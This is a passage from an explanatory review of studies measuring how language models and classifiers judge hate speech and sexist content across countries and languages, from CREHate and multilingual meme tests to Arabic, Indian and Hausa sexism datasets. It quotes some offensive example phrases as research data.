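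The researchers then asked five models whether each post was hateful, without naming a country. GPT-4, the most accurate, matched 80.6% of the American labels, 79.7% of the British, 78.0% of both the Australian and the South African, and 74.7% of the Singaporean. Singaporeans also agreed less among themselves, which makes their majority label harder to predict. But this disagreement doesn't explain the gap, because when Lee and colleagues looked only at posts on which all five people from a country had agreed, GPT-4 still matched 95.3% of the labels for the United States and 87.1% for Singapore.

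The result is early and rests largely on one model from 2023. GPT-3.5 matched British labels best and did worse on American labels than on Singaporean ones. The three open models showed no significant difference between countries on the full set.

Naming a country did not help GPT-4. Its agreement with Singaporean labels fell from 74.7% to 73.3% when it was asked whether a post was hateful "in Singapore". On value surveys, naming the country had brought the same family of models much closer to most countries' answers. Survey questions are directly about what people believe, but to judge hate speech the model has to work out how those beliefs apply to a particular insult.

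Cai and Zafarani (2025), in *Seeing Hate Differently*, used the CREHate data to test a newer model, GPT-5, on a different task, which was to predict how an individual annotator had labelled a post from background details such as the annotator's nationality, religion and sex. GPT-5 was right 71% of the time, while much smaller models that they fine-tuned on other CREHate posts reached about 76%. Cai and Zafarani don't give results by country, so their figures don't show whether GPT-5 still favours American labels.

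They do show how little a person's background helps predict their judgement. Their own system scored 77.4%, and it still scored 76.2% without the part that represented each annotator's background. Singaporeans even agreed with Americans more often than with each other.

### The same memes in five languages

*Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2024) is the nearest thing to a newer version of CREHate, but it covers memes. The researchers collected 300 English memes and translated the captions into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin. Native speakers corrected the translations, and the researchers left out captions that relied on wordplay. At least five people in each of five countries (the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China) then judged each meme in their own language.

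On average, pairs of countries agreed on 74% of the memes, compared with 79% for random mixed groups. Agreement was lowest between the United States and India, at 67%. By topic, it was lowest for memes about transgender people, at 61%, and Americans and Chinese agreed on only 42% of those.

One caption reads "just in time for new year in cologne", and Germans were the only group in which a majority considered it hateful. On New Year's Eve 2015, Cologne recorded about 1,200 criminal complaints, nearly half of them for sexual offences, which set off a dispute over Germany's refugee policy. A reader who doesn't know this sees a harmless remark about a party.

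Bui and colleagues asked seven people with ties to both countries why Americans and Indians disagreed. Over half of the explanations concerned sensitivity about minorities or differing social norms, and only 5.2% concerned a language error.

The researchers tested five vision-language models, which process pictures and text together. In 42 of 50 combinations of model, language and form of input, the model's verdicts matched American labels best. The best model scored 75.8% against American labels, 72.2% against German, 69.2% against Mexican, 68.7% against Chinese and 63.1% against Indian. The models still matched American labels best when prompted in the local language.

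A reluctance to flag anything would be a simpler explanation for part of this lead, because Americans called the fewest memes hateful (51%, against 55–63% elsewhere). It can't explain all of it, because the best model agreed more with German labels than with Mexican ones, even though Germans called more memes hateful. The memes also came from an English-language website, which may have made the jokes easier for Americans to recognise.

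### Memes made for local audiences

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, avoided the English starting point by using six existing datasets of memes in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish. Most of these memes come from the communities that speak the language. The German set, which has only 179 memes, is an exception because the researchers credit it to Multi3Hate, whose captions were first written in English. They tested seven vision-language models and varied the language of the caption, the language of the prompt, and whether the prompt included examples.

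A common way to moderate posts in many languages is to translate them into English first. Wang and colleagues imitated this with Google Translate and report that every model did best with the original caption. In one Arabic meme, the caption is an exaggerated complaint from a lovers' quarrel that means something close to "you've put me off dating". The literal translation, "You made me hate girls", combines the word "hate" with a protected group, which led to a false positive. Translation can also make models miss hate speech. Bengali captions often lost their sarcasm in English, which made hostile jokes look harmless.

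The test probably overstates the damage from translation, because the researchers translated the captions but not the words inside the pictures, so a model could see two languages at once. They also tested models that had some ability in the original language. A platform whose only good classifier works in English might still do better by translating Bengali content than by giving it to that classifier untranslated.

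The effect of the prompt was less consistent. The table gives each model's average F1 over the six languages. "Examples" means one example for each label, which native speakers chose as typical of local memes.

| Model | English prompt | Local-language prompt | English prompt with examples | Local-language prompt with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
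| GPT-4o-mini | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| CogVLM2 (English version) | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| CogVLM2 (Chinese version) | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

When prompts contained no examples, switching from English to the local language lowered the average score for five of the seven models. These figures don't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that local-language prompts improve detection. Adding examples to local-language prompts raised every model's average, though Gemini, the strongest model, gained almost nothing. Adding them to English prompts had mixed results, and Gemini's score on Italian memes fell from 0.68 to 0.58. The study used one fixed set of examples, so a different set might have changed the results.

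The averages also obscure a tradeoff between wrongly flagging harmless memes and missing hateful ones. With an English prompt and no examples, GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged 22% of harmless Arabic memes and missed 14% of hateful ones. An Arabic prompt raised the false-positive rate to 57% and halved the miss rate to 7%. Adding examples to the Arabic prompt reduced false positives to 10%, but the model then missed 36% of the hateful memes. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arabic prompt made the model react to sensitive words regardless of context, which would fit the jump in false positives. Gemini had the opposite problem with an English prompt, flagging only 4% of harmless Arabic memes but missing half of the hateful ones.

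### Harmless look-alikes in eleven languages

Ordinary test sets often let a system succeed by spotting offensive words. HateCheck, a set of short test sentences from 2021, makes this harder by including harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones. "We fought hard for queer rights" is harmless, while "That's only natural for a queer like you" is not. The four systems in the original study correctly classified only about 18–40% of harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, although they handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. A 2022 extension added ten languages, and native-speaking experts wrote or checked the sentences.

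In October 2026, a new study applied these tests to five open systems in all eleven languages. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, compared two groups of sentences in each language:

- **Harmless contrast cases** (882–973 per language) look like hate but aren't. They include neutral mentions of a group, replies that quote hate in order to condemn it, negated insults and harmless swearing, as well as reclaimed slurs in English.
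- **Implicit hate** (138–145 per language) demeans a group without using slurs, swearing or explicit insults.

A system that reacts to words alone will tend to flag the harmless group and let the hateful group through. The five systems were a keyword list, a fine-tuned toxicity classifier, and three guard models: Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters, Qwen3Guard with 8 billion, and PolyGuard with 7 billion.

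Sabadin and colleagues needed a score that didn't depend on where each system sets its threshold for flagging. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how well a system ranks hateful sentences above harmless ones. To calculate it, pair every hateful sentence with every harmless one:

AUC = (pairs in which the hateful sentence scores higher + half of the ties) / all pairs

Suppose two hateful sentences score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a hateful sentence with a harmless one, and the hateful sentence scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores have an AUC of about 0.5.

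For comparison, the researchers calculated how well individual native speakers had done when they labelled the same sentences for the original datasets. An annotator gives only a yes or a no, so the measure here is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of hateful sentences recognised + share of harmless sentences recognised) / 2

AUC and balanced accuracy are comparable because they are equal when every score is 0 or 1. Sabadin and colleagues counted a system as worse than the annotators in a language only if the gap was larger than sampling error could plausibly explain.

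| Language | Native speakers | PolyGuard | Qwen3Guard 8B | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Toxicity classifier | Keyword list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Dutch | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Italian | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Portuguese | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Spanish | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
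| Mandarin | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| French | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| German | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Polish | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Arabic | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Hindi (Latin letters) | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

The systems fell short of the human standard in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. The exceptions were PolyGuard in Dutch and the three guard models in French. The French standard was unusually low because annotators had labelled 55% of the harmless contrast cases hateful. The English standard was unusually high because the makers of the English set kept only sentences on which most annotators agreed with the intended label. Without English, the systems still fell short in 46 of 50 combinations.

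Both larger guard models did much better than the small one in nine languages, where the average AUC rose from 0.65 to 0.81. In Arabic the AUC rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54, even though PolyGuard's training data included both languages. The gap between these two languages and the other nine therefore widened as the models improved, much as the gap between India and Ethiopia on everyday knowledge widened with larger Llama models.

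The error rates show how this would affect users. In each cell, the first number is the share of harmless contrast cases that the system flagged, and the second is the share of implicit hate that it missed.

| System | English | Range for eight other languages | Arabic | Hindi (Latin letters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 53% / 61% | 14–42% / 54–85% | 4% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% / 42% | 39–62% / 19–54% | 44% / 52% | 58% / 19% |
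| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 41% / 15% | 40–50% / 19–42% | 43% / 50% | 23% / 72% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26% / 9% | 23–31% / 9–24% | 29% / 63% | 20% / 77% |
| PolyGuard | 61% / 1% | 59–65% / 1–6% | 69% / 16% | 57% / 40% |

The keyword list flags none of the Hindi test sentences, hateful or harmless, because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, and the sentences are in Latin letters, as much informal Hindi online is. If a platform reported only false positives, the list would look perfectly fair to Hindi speakers. A platform that upgraded from the smaller Qwen3Guard to the larger one would have flagged fewer harmless Arabic posts but left more hateful ones up, because the larger model missed 63% of Arabic hate and the smaller one 50%.

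Several features of the study make the systems look worse than they might be in practice. Developers built the guard models to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy, but Sabadin and colleagues used them for a different task. It might be reasonable for a guard model to block a request that quotes hate speech, but a moderator should leave up a post that quotes hate speech to condemn it. This mismatch probably inflates the false-positive rates, but it doesn't explain the results in Arabic and Hindi well, because it also applies in English.

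All three authors have roles at Tuteliq, a company that develops software for detecting harmful behaviour in conversations, and two of them founded it. They argue that systems should judge a message by what it does, not by the words it contains, which is Tuteliq's approach. They declared this interest, tested none of Tuteliq's products and released their code and results. The results show that the systems often fail to separate harm from messages that only resemble it, but not that a behaviour-based system would do better. The study included no large general-purpose model.

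### How chance creates a gap between languages

Even a system that treats every language equally will seem to favour some of them, because each language's error rate is measured on a limited sample. Sabadin and colleagues simulated this. For example, if a system wrongly flags exactly 10% of harmless posts in each of ten languages, a test with 100 posts per language will still show different error rates.

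1. The measured rate in each language varies around 10% with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points.
2. The highest and lowest of ten such measurements lie about 3.08 standard deviations apart on average.
3. The expected gap between the best and worst language is therefore 3.08 × 3 ≈ 9.2 points, although the system treats them all the same.

With 400 posts per language, the standard deviation halves, so the expected gap also halves, to 4.6 points. Comparing more languages widens the expected gap because there are more chances for an extreme result.

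Many sentences in the real test came from the same template with only the target group changed, so they were not fully independent evidence. The implicit hate sentences in each language came from only about 20 templates. Sabadin and colleagues shuffled whole templates between languages to estimate the gap expected by chance.

For the larger Qwen3Guard, the miss rates in English and Hindi were 68.6 points apart, while chance would produce a gap of about 23.5. Without Hindi, the gap between English and Arabic was still 54.9 points, against 20.1 by chance. PolyGuard's largest gap in miss rates was 39.3 points, against 12.7 by chance. This is strong evidence that these models protect speakers of some languages less.

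The evidence that the models over-flag some languages more than others is much weaker. False-positive rates differed between languages by 11.2 points for the larger Qwen3Guard and 12.3 for PolyGuard. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that chance alone would produce gaps of 11.6 and 12.6 points if the models treated all languages equally. Arabic has PolyGuard's highest false-positive rate, at 69%, and they present it as a case where one language suffers most from both errors, but PolyGuard's gap between languages is no larger than chance would produce.

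### African and Southeast Asian languages, and chatbots' refusals

None of the eleven languages has very little text online. Sabadin and colleagues summarise two other projects that cover some languages with less. *AfriHate* (2025) gathered posts in 15 African languages and had native speakers who knew the local culture label them. Models' performance depended heavily on the language. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) applied the HateCheck approach to Southeast Asian languages and found that models were least accurate in Tagalog and had persistent trouble with implicit hate.

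Chatbots also moderate content when they refuse to answer or hedge. *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, which Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026, analyzed over 700,000 replies from 15 models to sensitive statements and questions in 13 languages. Models refused or hedged most often in Zulu (33.8%) and least often in Portuguese (22.4%). German had the most outright refusals (13.3%) even though models have plenty of German text to train on, so a shortage of text in a language can't explain the whole pattern.

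These rates are a poor guide to how the models would judge a post. If a user wrote that gay people were a burden on society and the model strongly disagreed, the researchers counted the reply as moderated, although many people would consider it a good answer.

They also sent the prompts from 12 countries and found that models refused or hedged most often in Russia, at a rate of 33.0% compared with an average of 29.8%. But only three of the eight online models were available there. These included Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refused or hedged more than any other model, but not GPT-4.1, which did so least. The higher rate may therefore come from the mix of models rather than from any model responding differently to users in Russia.

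### Is culture at fault, or weak language skills?

CREHate gives the clearest evidence of a cultural difference. GPT-4 judged each English post once, and the researchers compared that judgment with labels from five countries. On the mostly North American posts, GPT-4 matched American labels 6.8 points more often than Singaporean ones. On posts from the other four countries, the difference was 4.7 points. GPT-4's judgments of what was hateful were closer to the Americans' even on posts it could presumably read well, so difficulty with Singaporean slang probably doesn't fully explain the gap.

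That is a difference in standards, and it need not come from faulty reasoning. A model might understand exactly why a remark offends people in Singapore and still apply an American threshold. Or it might miss the point of the remark, as someone unaware of what happened in Cologne would miss the point of the German meme. Only the second is a failure of contextual reasoning, and agreement with a country's labels can't distinguish them. (For an American post, an American standard may even be the right one.)

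In the eleven-language test, weak language skills are a more likely cause than a Western viewpoint. If that viewpoint were the main problem, the guard models should have had trouble with Mandarin too, but the larger Qwen3Guard did slightly better in Mandarin than in German or Polish. Qwen models train on a great deal of Chinese text. The Hindi sentences were written in Latin letters, which may well have confused the guard models, since the much simpler toxicity classifier ranked the same sentences better than any of them. The Arabic result is harder to explain, because native speakers could tell the sentences apart and the developers claim their models cover the language. The test can't show whether the models misread the Arabic or misjudged what it implied.

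Some over-flagging is unrelated to foreign languages or cultures. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, gave GPT-4o harmless English comments and found that roughly half of those it wrongly flagged contained no offensive term. GPT-3.5 Turbo classified even "Yes you are." as toxic. Without the surrounding conversation, a model has to infer a comment's context, and it can get this wrong in any language.

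*When Does Hate Transfer?* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026), a study of training data, comes closest to separating language from culture. The researchers fine-tuned a separate Llama model on hate speech in each of 14 languages and tested each model on the other 13. Similarity between languages was the best predictor that they measured of how well a model did on another language, with a rank correlation of 0.46, but it left much unexplained. For example, a model trained on Indonesian scored 79 on Persian, almost as high as one trained on Persian (80), although the two languages are unrelated. The Persian training set was small, which helps explain why training on Persian gave so little advantage.

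Models trained on one language caught open insults well even in a distant language, but did not do as well on remarks that relied on history or politics. A model trained on Spanish caught crude Chinese insults against feminists, but struggled with a comment that an emperor's lifelong reputation "was ruined at the hands of the Yang family", an allusion used to discredit women. A model trained on Korean did better on such comments. Bokaei and colleagues suspect shared culture is the reason, but they noticed the pattern while reading examples and did not measure culture. The Korean and Chinese datasets may simply cover similar topics.

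## What goes wrong when models judge sexist content?

General language models and fine-tuned classifiers can get similar scores on sexist content while making opposite mistakes. In the most detailed study so far, which covers Arabic comments, GPT-5.6 Terra flagged religious advice and ordinary arguments about marriage, while the classifiers missed sexism that contained no open insult. Defaulting to Western norms may explain part of this over-flagging, but models built for Arabic also over-flagged. Studies from India, Nigeria and Poland show that whether a comment is abusive can depend on a single local word. Other experiments show that a model's judgment of a quarrel or an abusive relationship can change when the man and the woman swap roles.

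### Comments in three Arabic dialects

For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected YouTube comments on 68 videos about subjects such as marriage, women's work, the hijab and harassment. They chose videos by topic instead of searching for slurs, so that the sexist and harmless comments would come from the same discussions. Their dataset, MuDAS, has 6,731 comments: 2,257 in Saudi Arabic, 2,149 in Egyptian and 2,325 in Moroccan.

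Three native speakers of each dialect labelled all of its comments. All nine annotators were citizens of their dialect's country, were born there and still lived there. Each group had two men and one woman, all aged 20 to 31.

The guidelines count a comment as sexist if it belittles women, discriminates against them, repeats stereotypes about them or excuses harm to them. This includes benevolent sexism, which sounds kind but treats women as delicate and dependent. The guidelines give the example of a comment that a woman is a jewel whom a man must guard. Criticising an individual woman for reasons unrelated to her gender doesn't count as sexist, and neither does criticising discrimination.

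The three annotators disagreed on 34.1% of the comments. Carelessness explains little of this, because every annotator got at least 95% of the hidden check questions right. They seem to have had different thresholds for sexism, since one Moroccan annotator called 33% of the comments sexist and another called 55% sexist.

### Opposite errors behind similar scores

Bazaid and Zubiaga fine-tuned two Arabic language models, AraBERT and MARBERT, as classifiers. They also gave GPT-5.6 Terra the annotators' definition and 24 labelled examples. On 1,347 comments held out from training, GPT-5.6 Terra had a Macro-F1 of 0.799, and AraBERT, the better of the two fine-tuned models, had 0.771. This lead is small, and whether it is statistically reliable depends on how the researchers combine repeated runs.

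Measured against the annotators' majority label, GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged about 206 comments as sexist (a false-positive rate of about 27%) and missed 64 (a miss rate of 11%). The classifiers labelled slightly fewer comments sexist than the annotators' majority did. They missed 20–22% of the comments that all three annotators had called sexist, while GPT-5.6 Terra missed 7%. But GPT-5.6 Terra also flagged 18–23% of the comments that no annotator had called sexist, compared with 12–14% for the classifiers.

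The 27% figure is probably higher than it would be on ordinary YouTube comments. Sexist comments are rare, so the researchers used a small Llama model to find likely ones and included more of those in the test. Another language model had therefore already flagged many of the test's harmless comments as likely sexist.

One person sorted 245 errors by type of comment. The table shows the harmless comments that only GPT-5.6 Terra got wrong and the sexist comments that only the two classifiers got wrong.

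| Wrongly flagged by GPT-5.6 Terra | Number | Missed by both classifiers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious or modesty advice | 35 | Sexist generalisation inside a longer comment | 21 |
| Neutral debate about roles, money or law | 22 | Prescriptive or benevolent gender roles | 20 |
| Attack on one particular woman | 12 | Victim-blaming | 9 |
| Derogatory generalisation about women | 8 | Sarcasm, metaphor or insult to one woman | 9 |
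| Speech against sexism | 5 | Policing of women's modesty | 8 |
| Other | 7 | Other | 6 |
| **Total** | **89** | **Total** | **73** |

The classifiers tended to miss sexism that had no obvious signal words. In one Egyptian comment, a pharmacist says that most psychiatric medication goes to "spinsters and divorced women". All three annotators called it sexist, but the insult is phrased as a claim about who takes medicine, in a comment that starts by agreeing with someone. A Saudi commenter writes that "the wife's duty is obedience and raising the children". The classifiers were trained on only about 4,600 comments, which may be too few for them to learn to detect sexist instructions that aren't rude.

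### Advice about the hijab

GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged 35 pieces of religious or modesty advice. In 23 of these cases, every annotator, including the woman in each group, had judged the advice not sexist. One is an Egyptian comment that reads, "Sister, the hijab is an obligation for us as Muslim women, not a choice."

The definition in the prompt had four parts, and three clearly don't apply. The comment doesn't demean women, make a claim about what they are like or justify harming them. The fourth part, discrimination, is open to argument. A reader who sees the hijab as a restriction on women will notice that "not a choice" denies them a freedom that men have. The annotators more likely saw one believer reminding another of a duty they share, like a reminder to fast. The wording supports this reading, since the writer includes herself in the obligation and threatens no penalty. GPT-5.6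 Terra answered only yes or no, so its output doesn't show which reading led to the flag.

The annotators' guidelines include two boundary cases. "If you respected yourself, nothing would have happened to you" is sexist because it blames a woman for what someone did to her. "Not wearing a hijab does not mean she deserves to be harassed" is not sexist, although it mentions the hijab and harassment together. A system that reacts to the subject of modesty will tend to flag both. To tell them apart, it has to determine whether the writer is using a norm to excuse harm. GPT-5.6 Terra's prompt included the definition but not these cases.

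Context could still change the verdict on the Egyptian comment. The same words might be harassment if dozens of strangers posted them under a video of a woman who had just taken off her hijab. No model in the study received a description of the video. Of the 14 sexist comments that the classifiers and both versions of the GPT-5.6 Terra prompt all missed, six were sexist only in light of the video or the surrounding thread.

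The categories are less reliable than the scores. Only one person sorted the comments, and in nearly every category, all the comments have the same majority label from the annotators. For example, all the "religious or modesty advice" was labelled not sexist and all the "policing of women's modesty" was labelled sexist, so the coder may have partly relied on the labels to tell the two apart. The coder also looked only at errors, so we don't know what share of all the religious advice GPT-5.6 Terra flagged. If the comments contained a lot of such advice, 35 mistakes could be a fairly low rate.

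### Is the over-flagging a Western bias?

On value surveys, most models give more secular answers than people in Arab countries do, and a secular reader is more likely to see religious dress rules as discrimination. If those values carry over into moderation, they could explain the hijab errors, but this explanation does not fit several other results from the same study well.

Bazaid and Zubiaga also tested four models that developers had built for Arabic or adapted to it: ALLaM, Fanar, Jais-2 and Atlas-Chat. These flagged between 27% and 52% of the comments that no annotator had called sexist, which is worse than GPT-5.6 Terra. On the Egyptian comments, Fanar called more than twice as many sexist as the annotators' majority did. (Jais-2 was an exception on the Saudi and Moroccan comments, where it flagged too few.)

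This is weaker evidence against a Western bias than it seems. The four models are small and did worse overall than the classifiers, so they may over-flag because they are bad at the task in general. Nobody sorted their errors into categories, so they may not have had more trouble with religious advice than with other content. They could also have picked up a Western bias in training, since training a model on another model's answers can pass on that model's preferences.

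The language of the instructions made little difference to GPT-5.6 Terra, whose average Macro-F1 with examples was 0.785 in English and 0.781 in Arabic. If English instructions had led it to apply an English speaker's standard, Arabic instructions should have improved its scores. Across all five language models, English instructions produced higher scores in 34 of 40 comparisons, by 0.04 on average. Most of that advantage came from the Arabic-centred models, which apparently follow instructions better in English.

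GPT-5.6 Terra's threshold for sexism was also similar to that of some people in the region. The model agreed with two of the Moroccan annotators on 83–85% of comments and with the third, who called far fewer comments sexist, on 73%. The classifiers agreed with each of the three at about the same rate.

Models also over-flag English content, where a clash with Arab norms can't be the reason. Wang and colleagues documented GPT-4o's false alarms on English comments, drawn partly from the comment sections of about fifty news websites. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that the model MiniMax misclassified 27 of 173 posts that quoted hate speech to challenge it, with the errors spread evenly across the groups attacked. *Online Anti-sexist Speech* (2025) reports that most of the models tested overestimated both how much political discussion was sexist and how much opposed sexism.

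But models don't always over-flag. *Beyond Binary Moderation* (2025) tested models on comments from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The best model was usually right when it flagged a comment, but it missed sarcasm and other subtle sexism, much as the Arabic classifiers did. Whether a model flags too much or too little evidently depends on the material and the prompt.

The wording of the definition also affects how many comments a model wrongly flags as sexist. When Bazaid and Zubiaga replaced the annotators' definition with one that covered sexism against anyone, GPT-5.6 Terra's false positives rose from 206 to 238. Many of the additional false positives were criticisms of men, which the annotators had not been asked to count. The increase occurred on the Moroccan comments but not on the Saudi ones.

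The simplest explanation is that GPT-5.6 Terra has a low threshold for calling anything about gender sexist, and religious advice about women's clothes often crosses it. The model may also be biased against religious content specifically, but the study can't detect this because it doesn't compare religious rules with equally strict secular ones, such as a school's dress code for girls.

### Egyptian comments and Egyptian annotators

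GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.837 on the Moroccan comments, 0.782 on the Saudi ones and 0.737 on the Egyptian ones. All four Arabic-centred models also did worst on Egyptian Arabic, although it is one of the most widely understood dialects.

Bazaid and Zubiaga ruled out two explanations for most of the gap. The Egyptian test set has fewer sexist and fewer contested comments, but this accounts for at most 0.027 of gaps of 0.07 to 0.17. Egyptian comments are also further from standard written Arabic, but within each dialect GPT-5.6 Terra's error rate barely rose as comments became more dialectal.

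Differences between the annotators could explain much of what remains. By majority vote, the Egyptian annotators labeled 34.5% of comments sexist, the lowest share of the three groups. A model that flags many comments will look worst when judged against the annotators who flag the fewest. But each dialect had its own annotators, so the study can't separate differences in how strict the annotators were from differences in how hard the comments were to judge.

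### Can a model learn where people disagree?

The models made errors on 30–45% of contested comments and on 9–23% of unanimous ones. Some of the errors on contested comments barely count as errors. When annotators split two to one, a randomly chosen annotator has a one in three chance of disagreeing with the majority label, which is close to the models' error rate. In 19 of the sorted errors, the comment made a derogatory generalisation about women but had a majority label of "not sexist". In 14 of these cases, one annotator had called the comment sexist, so a model that flagged it agreed with a native speaker but was marked wrong.

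Researchers can keep this information in training instead of discarding it. Bazaid and Zubiaga compared three methods:

- **Majority labels:** the classifier learns "sexist" or "not sexist", whatever the margin.
- **Soft labels:** the classifier learns the share of annotators who said "sexist", so a comment with two votes out of three has a target of 0.67.
- **Separate annotators:** the classifier has one output for each annotator and learns to predict how that person would vote.

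They measured how close each prediction came to the real split with this formula, in which *s* is the share of annotators who called the comment sexist and *p* is the share the model predicted:

distance = 2 × |s − p|

The average distance across both classifiers and the three dialects was 0.508 with majority labels, 0.486 with soft labels and 0.470 with separate annotators. Macro-F1 barely changed, staying between 0.751 and 0.755. Most of the individual reductions in distance were too small to be statistically reliable.

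A classifier can also have a lower distance without identifying which comments divide people. Suppose all three annotators call one comment sexist and two of the three call another sexist. A classifier that predicts 1 for both has distances of 0 and 0.67. If it becomes less confident about everything and predicts 0.8 for both, the distances are 0.4 and 0.27. It is closer on the contested comment and further away on the unanimous one, and the average hasn't changed.

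Soft labels had much the same effect in practice. On the combined test set, they reduced AraBERT's distance by 0.21 on contested comments and increased it by 0.08 on unanimous ones. A platform that cares most about difficult cases might accept that trade-off.

A more useful system would pick out the contested comments and send them to human reviewers, but none of the models could reliably identify them. The best classifier ranked contested comments above unanimous ones with an AUC of 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. A baseline using only word frequencies scored 0.59–0.60, and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.54–0.62. A model's uncertainty about a comment is therefore a weak predictor of whether people would disagree about it.

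GPT-5.6 Terra improved modestly when the researchers changed the question to how many of three Arabic-speaking annotators would call a comment sexist. Its Macro-F1 rose from 0.799 to 0.809, and the distance fell from 0.467 to 0.398. The smaller Arabic-centred models did poorly with the same question. Jais-2 answered "3" for almost every comment, and 958 of Fanar's 1,347 replies on the combined test set gave numbers higher than 3.

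Compared with the ordinary prompt, asking GPT-5.6 Terra to imitate a specific annotator, with eight examples of that person's labels, made its predictions slightly more accurate for the Saudi and Egyptian annotators and slightly less accurate for the Moroccan ones.

Describing the annotator in the prompt seems to work no better than giving examples. In *Demographic Biases and Gaps in the Perception of Sexism*, Tavarez-Rodríguez, Sánchez-Vega and López-Monroy (2025) used 7,958 tweets, each labelled by six people of different ages and genders. They told Llama-3.1-8B to answer as a person of a certain gender, age and country. Its answers correlated at 0.56 with the share of annotators who saw sexism, versus 0.59 without that instruction. The small Gemini model they tested also did worse with the full description, but slightly better when the prompt mentioned only gender. Both models are old,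 and much larger ones might play these roles better.

### Who is the post aimed at?

Annotators can disagree because each imagines a different situation. An Indian project had this problem while building Uli, a browser tool that hides abusive posts from its users. *The Uli Dataset* (Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues, 2023) describes how activists and researchers labelled about 23,000 tweets in Hindi, Tamil and Indian English in 2022. Most of these annotators had experienced gendered abuse or worked with people who had.

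In early trials, the annotators didn't know who had written a post or to whom, so they filled in the missing context themselves. The team then split its main question in two. Annotators had to say whether a post was gendered abuse if it was aimed at a woman or another person of a marginalised gender, and whether it was abuse if it wasn't. At least one annotator gave different answers to the two questions on 40% of the Hindi posts, 20% of the Tamil ones and 18% of the English ones. A moderation system that has only the text of those posts lacks information about the target that would change the verdict.

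Splitting the question didn't produce much agreement. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement between annotators ranged from 0.26 to 0.49 on the two questions, depending on the language. They agreed more about whether a Tamil post was explicit or aggressive (0.72), which is easier to judge from the words.

The interviewees weren't worried about over-flagging. They had in mind a tool that each user could choose to install, and they preferred losing some harmless posts to seeing more abuse. Wrongly flagging a post is more serious when a platform removes it for everyone, so a false-positive rate of 27% might be tolerable in Uli but unacceptable on YouTube.

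In 2023 the project invited other teams to build classifiers with its data. *Overview of the 2023 ICON Shared Task on Gendered Abuse Detection* (Vaidya, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) reports that nine teams registered and two submitted results. The better team's F1 was 0.616, and it fell to 0.572 when the team added other datasets of abusive language to its training. Arora and colleagues had scored between 0.70 and 0.85 on the two abuse questions with XLM-T, a model trained on Twitter posts. The competitors used an older kind of neural network, so their scores are a poor guide to how hard the task is.

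One post from the competition data calls a group of girls "stupid", "horrible" and "420's". In much of the world, 420 refers to cannabis. In India it means a cheat, after the section of the old penal code that dealt with cheating. A model could flag this post without knowing the Indian meaning, because the other insults are plain. If the post had said only that an actress was "a total 420", a model with American associations might have taken it for a remark about drugs.

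### A question in Hausa

Hausa is one of Africa's most widely spoken languages, and most of its speakers live in Nigeria and Niger. For *Dataset Creation and Baseline Models for Sexism Detection in Hausa* (2025), Muhammad, Hassan and Inuwa-Dutse asked 66 native speakers to define sexism and give examples of it. The researchers combined these examples with sentences that human translators had adapted from an English dataset.

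With five examples in the prompt, GPT-5 had an F1 of 0.86, slightly ahead of the best fine-tuned classifier (0.84). With ten examples, its reported F1 dropped to 0.73. The study doesn't explain the drop, and the figures for that run are slightly inconsistent, because a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.73 give an F1 of 0.70.

In one error, GPT-5 flagged a question about a common sexist saying as sexist. The saying, *Mace ta fi kyau a cikin gida* ("A woman is best suited to the home"), was offered by speakers as a typical sexist statement. The researchers also tested *Mace ko za tafi kyau a cikin gida ne*, which uses nearly the same words to ask whether this is so. GPT-5 detected the stereotype but missed that the writer was asking about it, whereas native speakers labelled the question "not sexist" because the writer is seeking clarification.

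A sentence ending in *ne* can still be sexist. GPT-5 also misjudged *Mace ta san zafin nema ne*, this time missing a remark that the annotators considered sexist. A keyword rule based on the particle would fix only one of the two errors. Telling a sincere question from a sarcastic one requires knowing how people use the phrase, and probably who is speaking.

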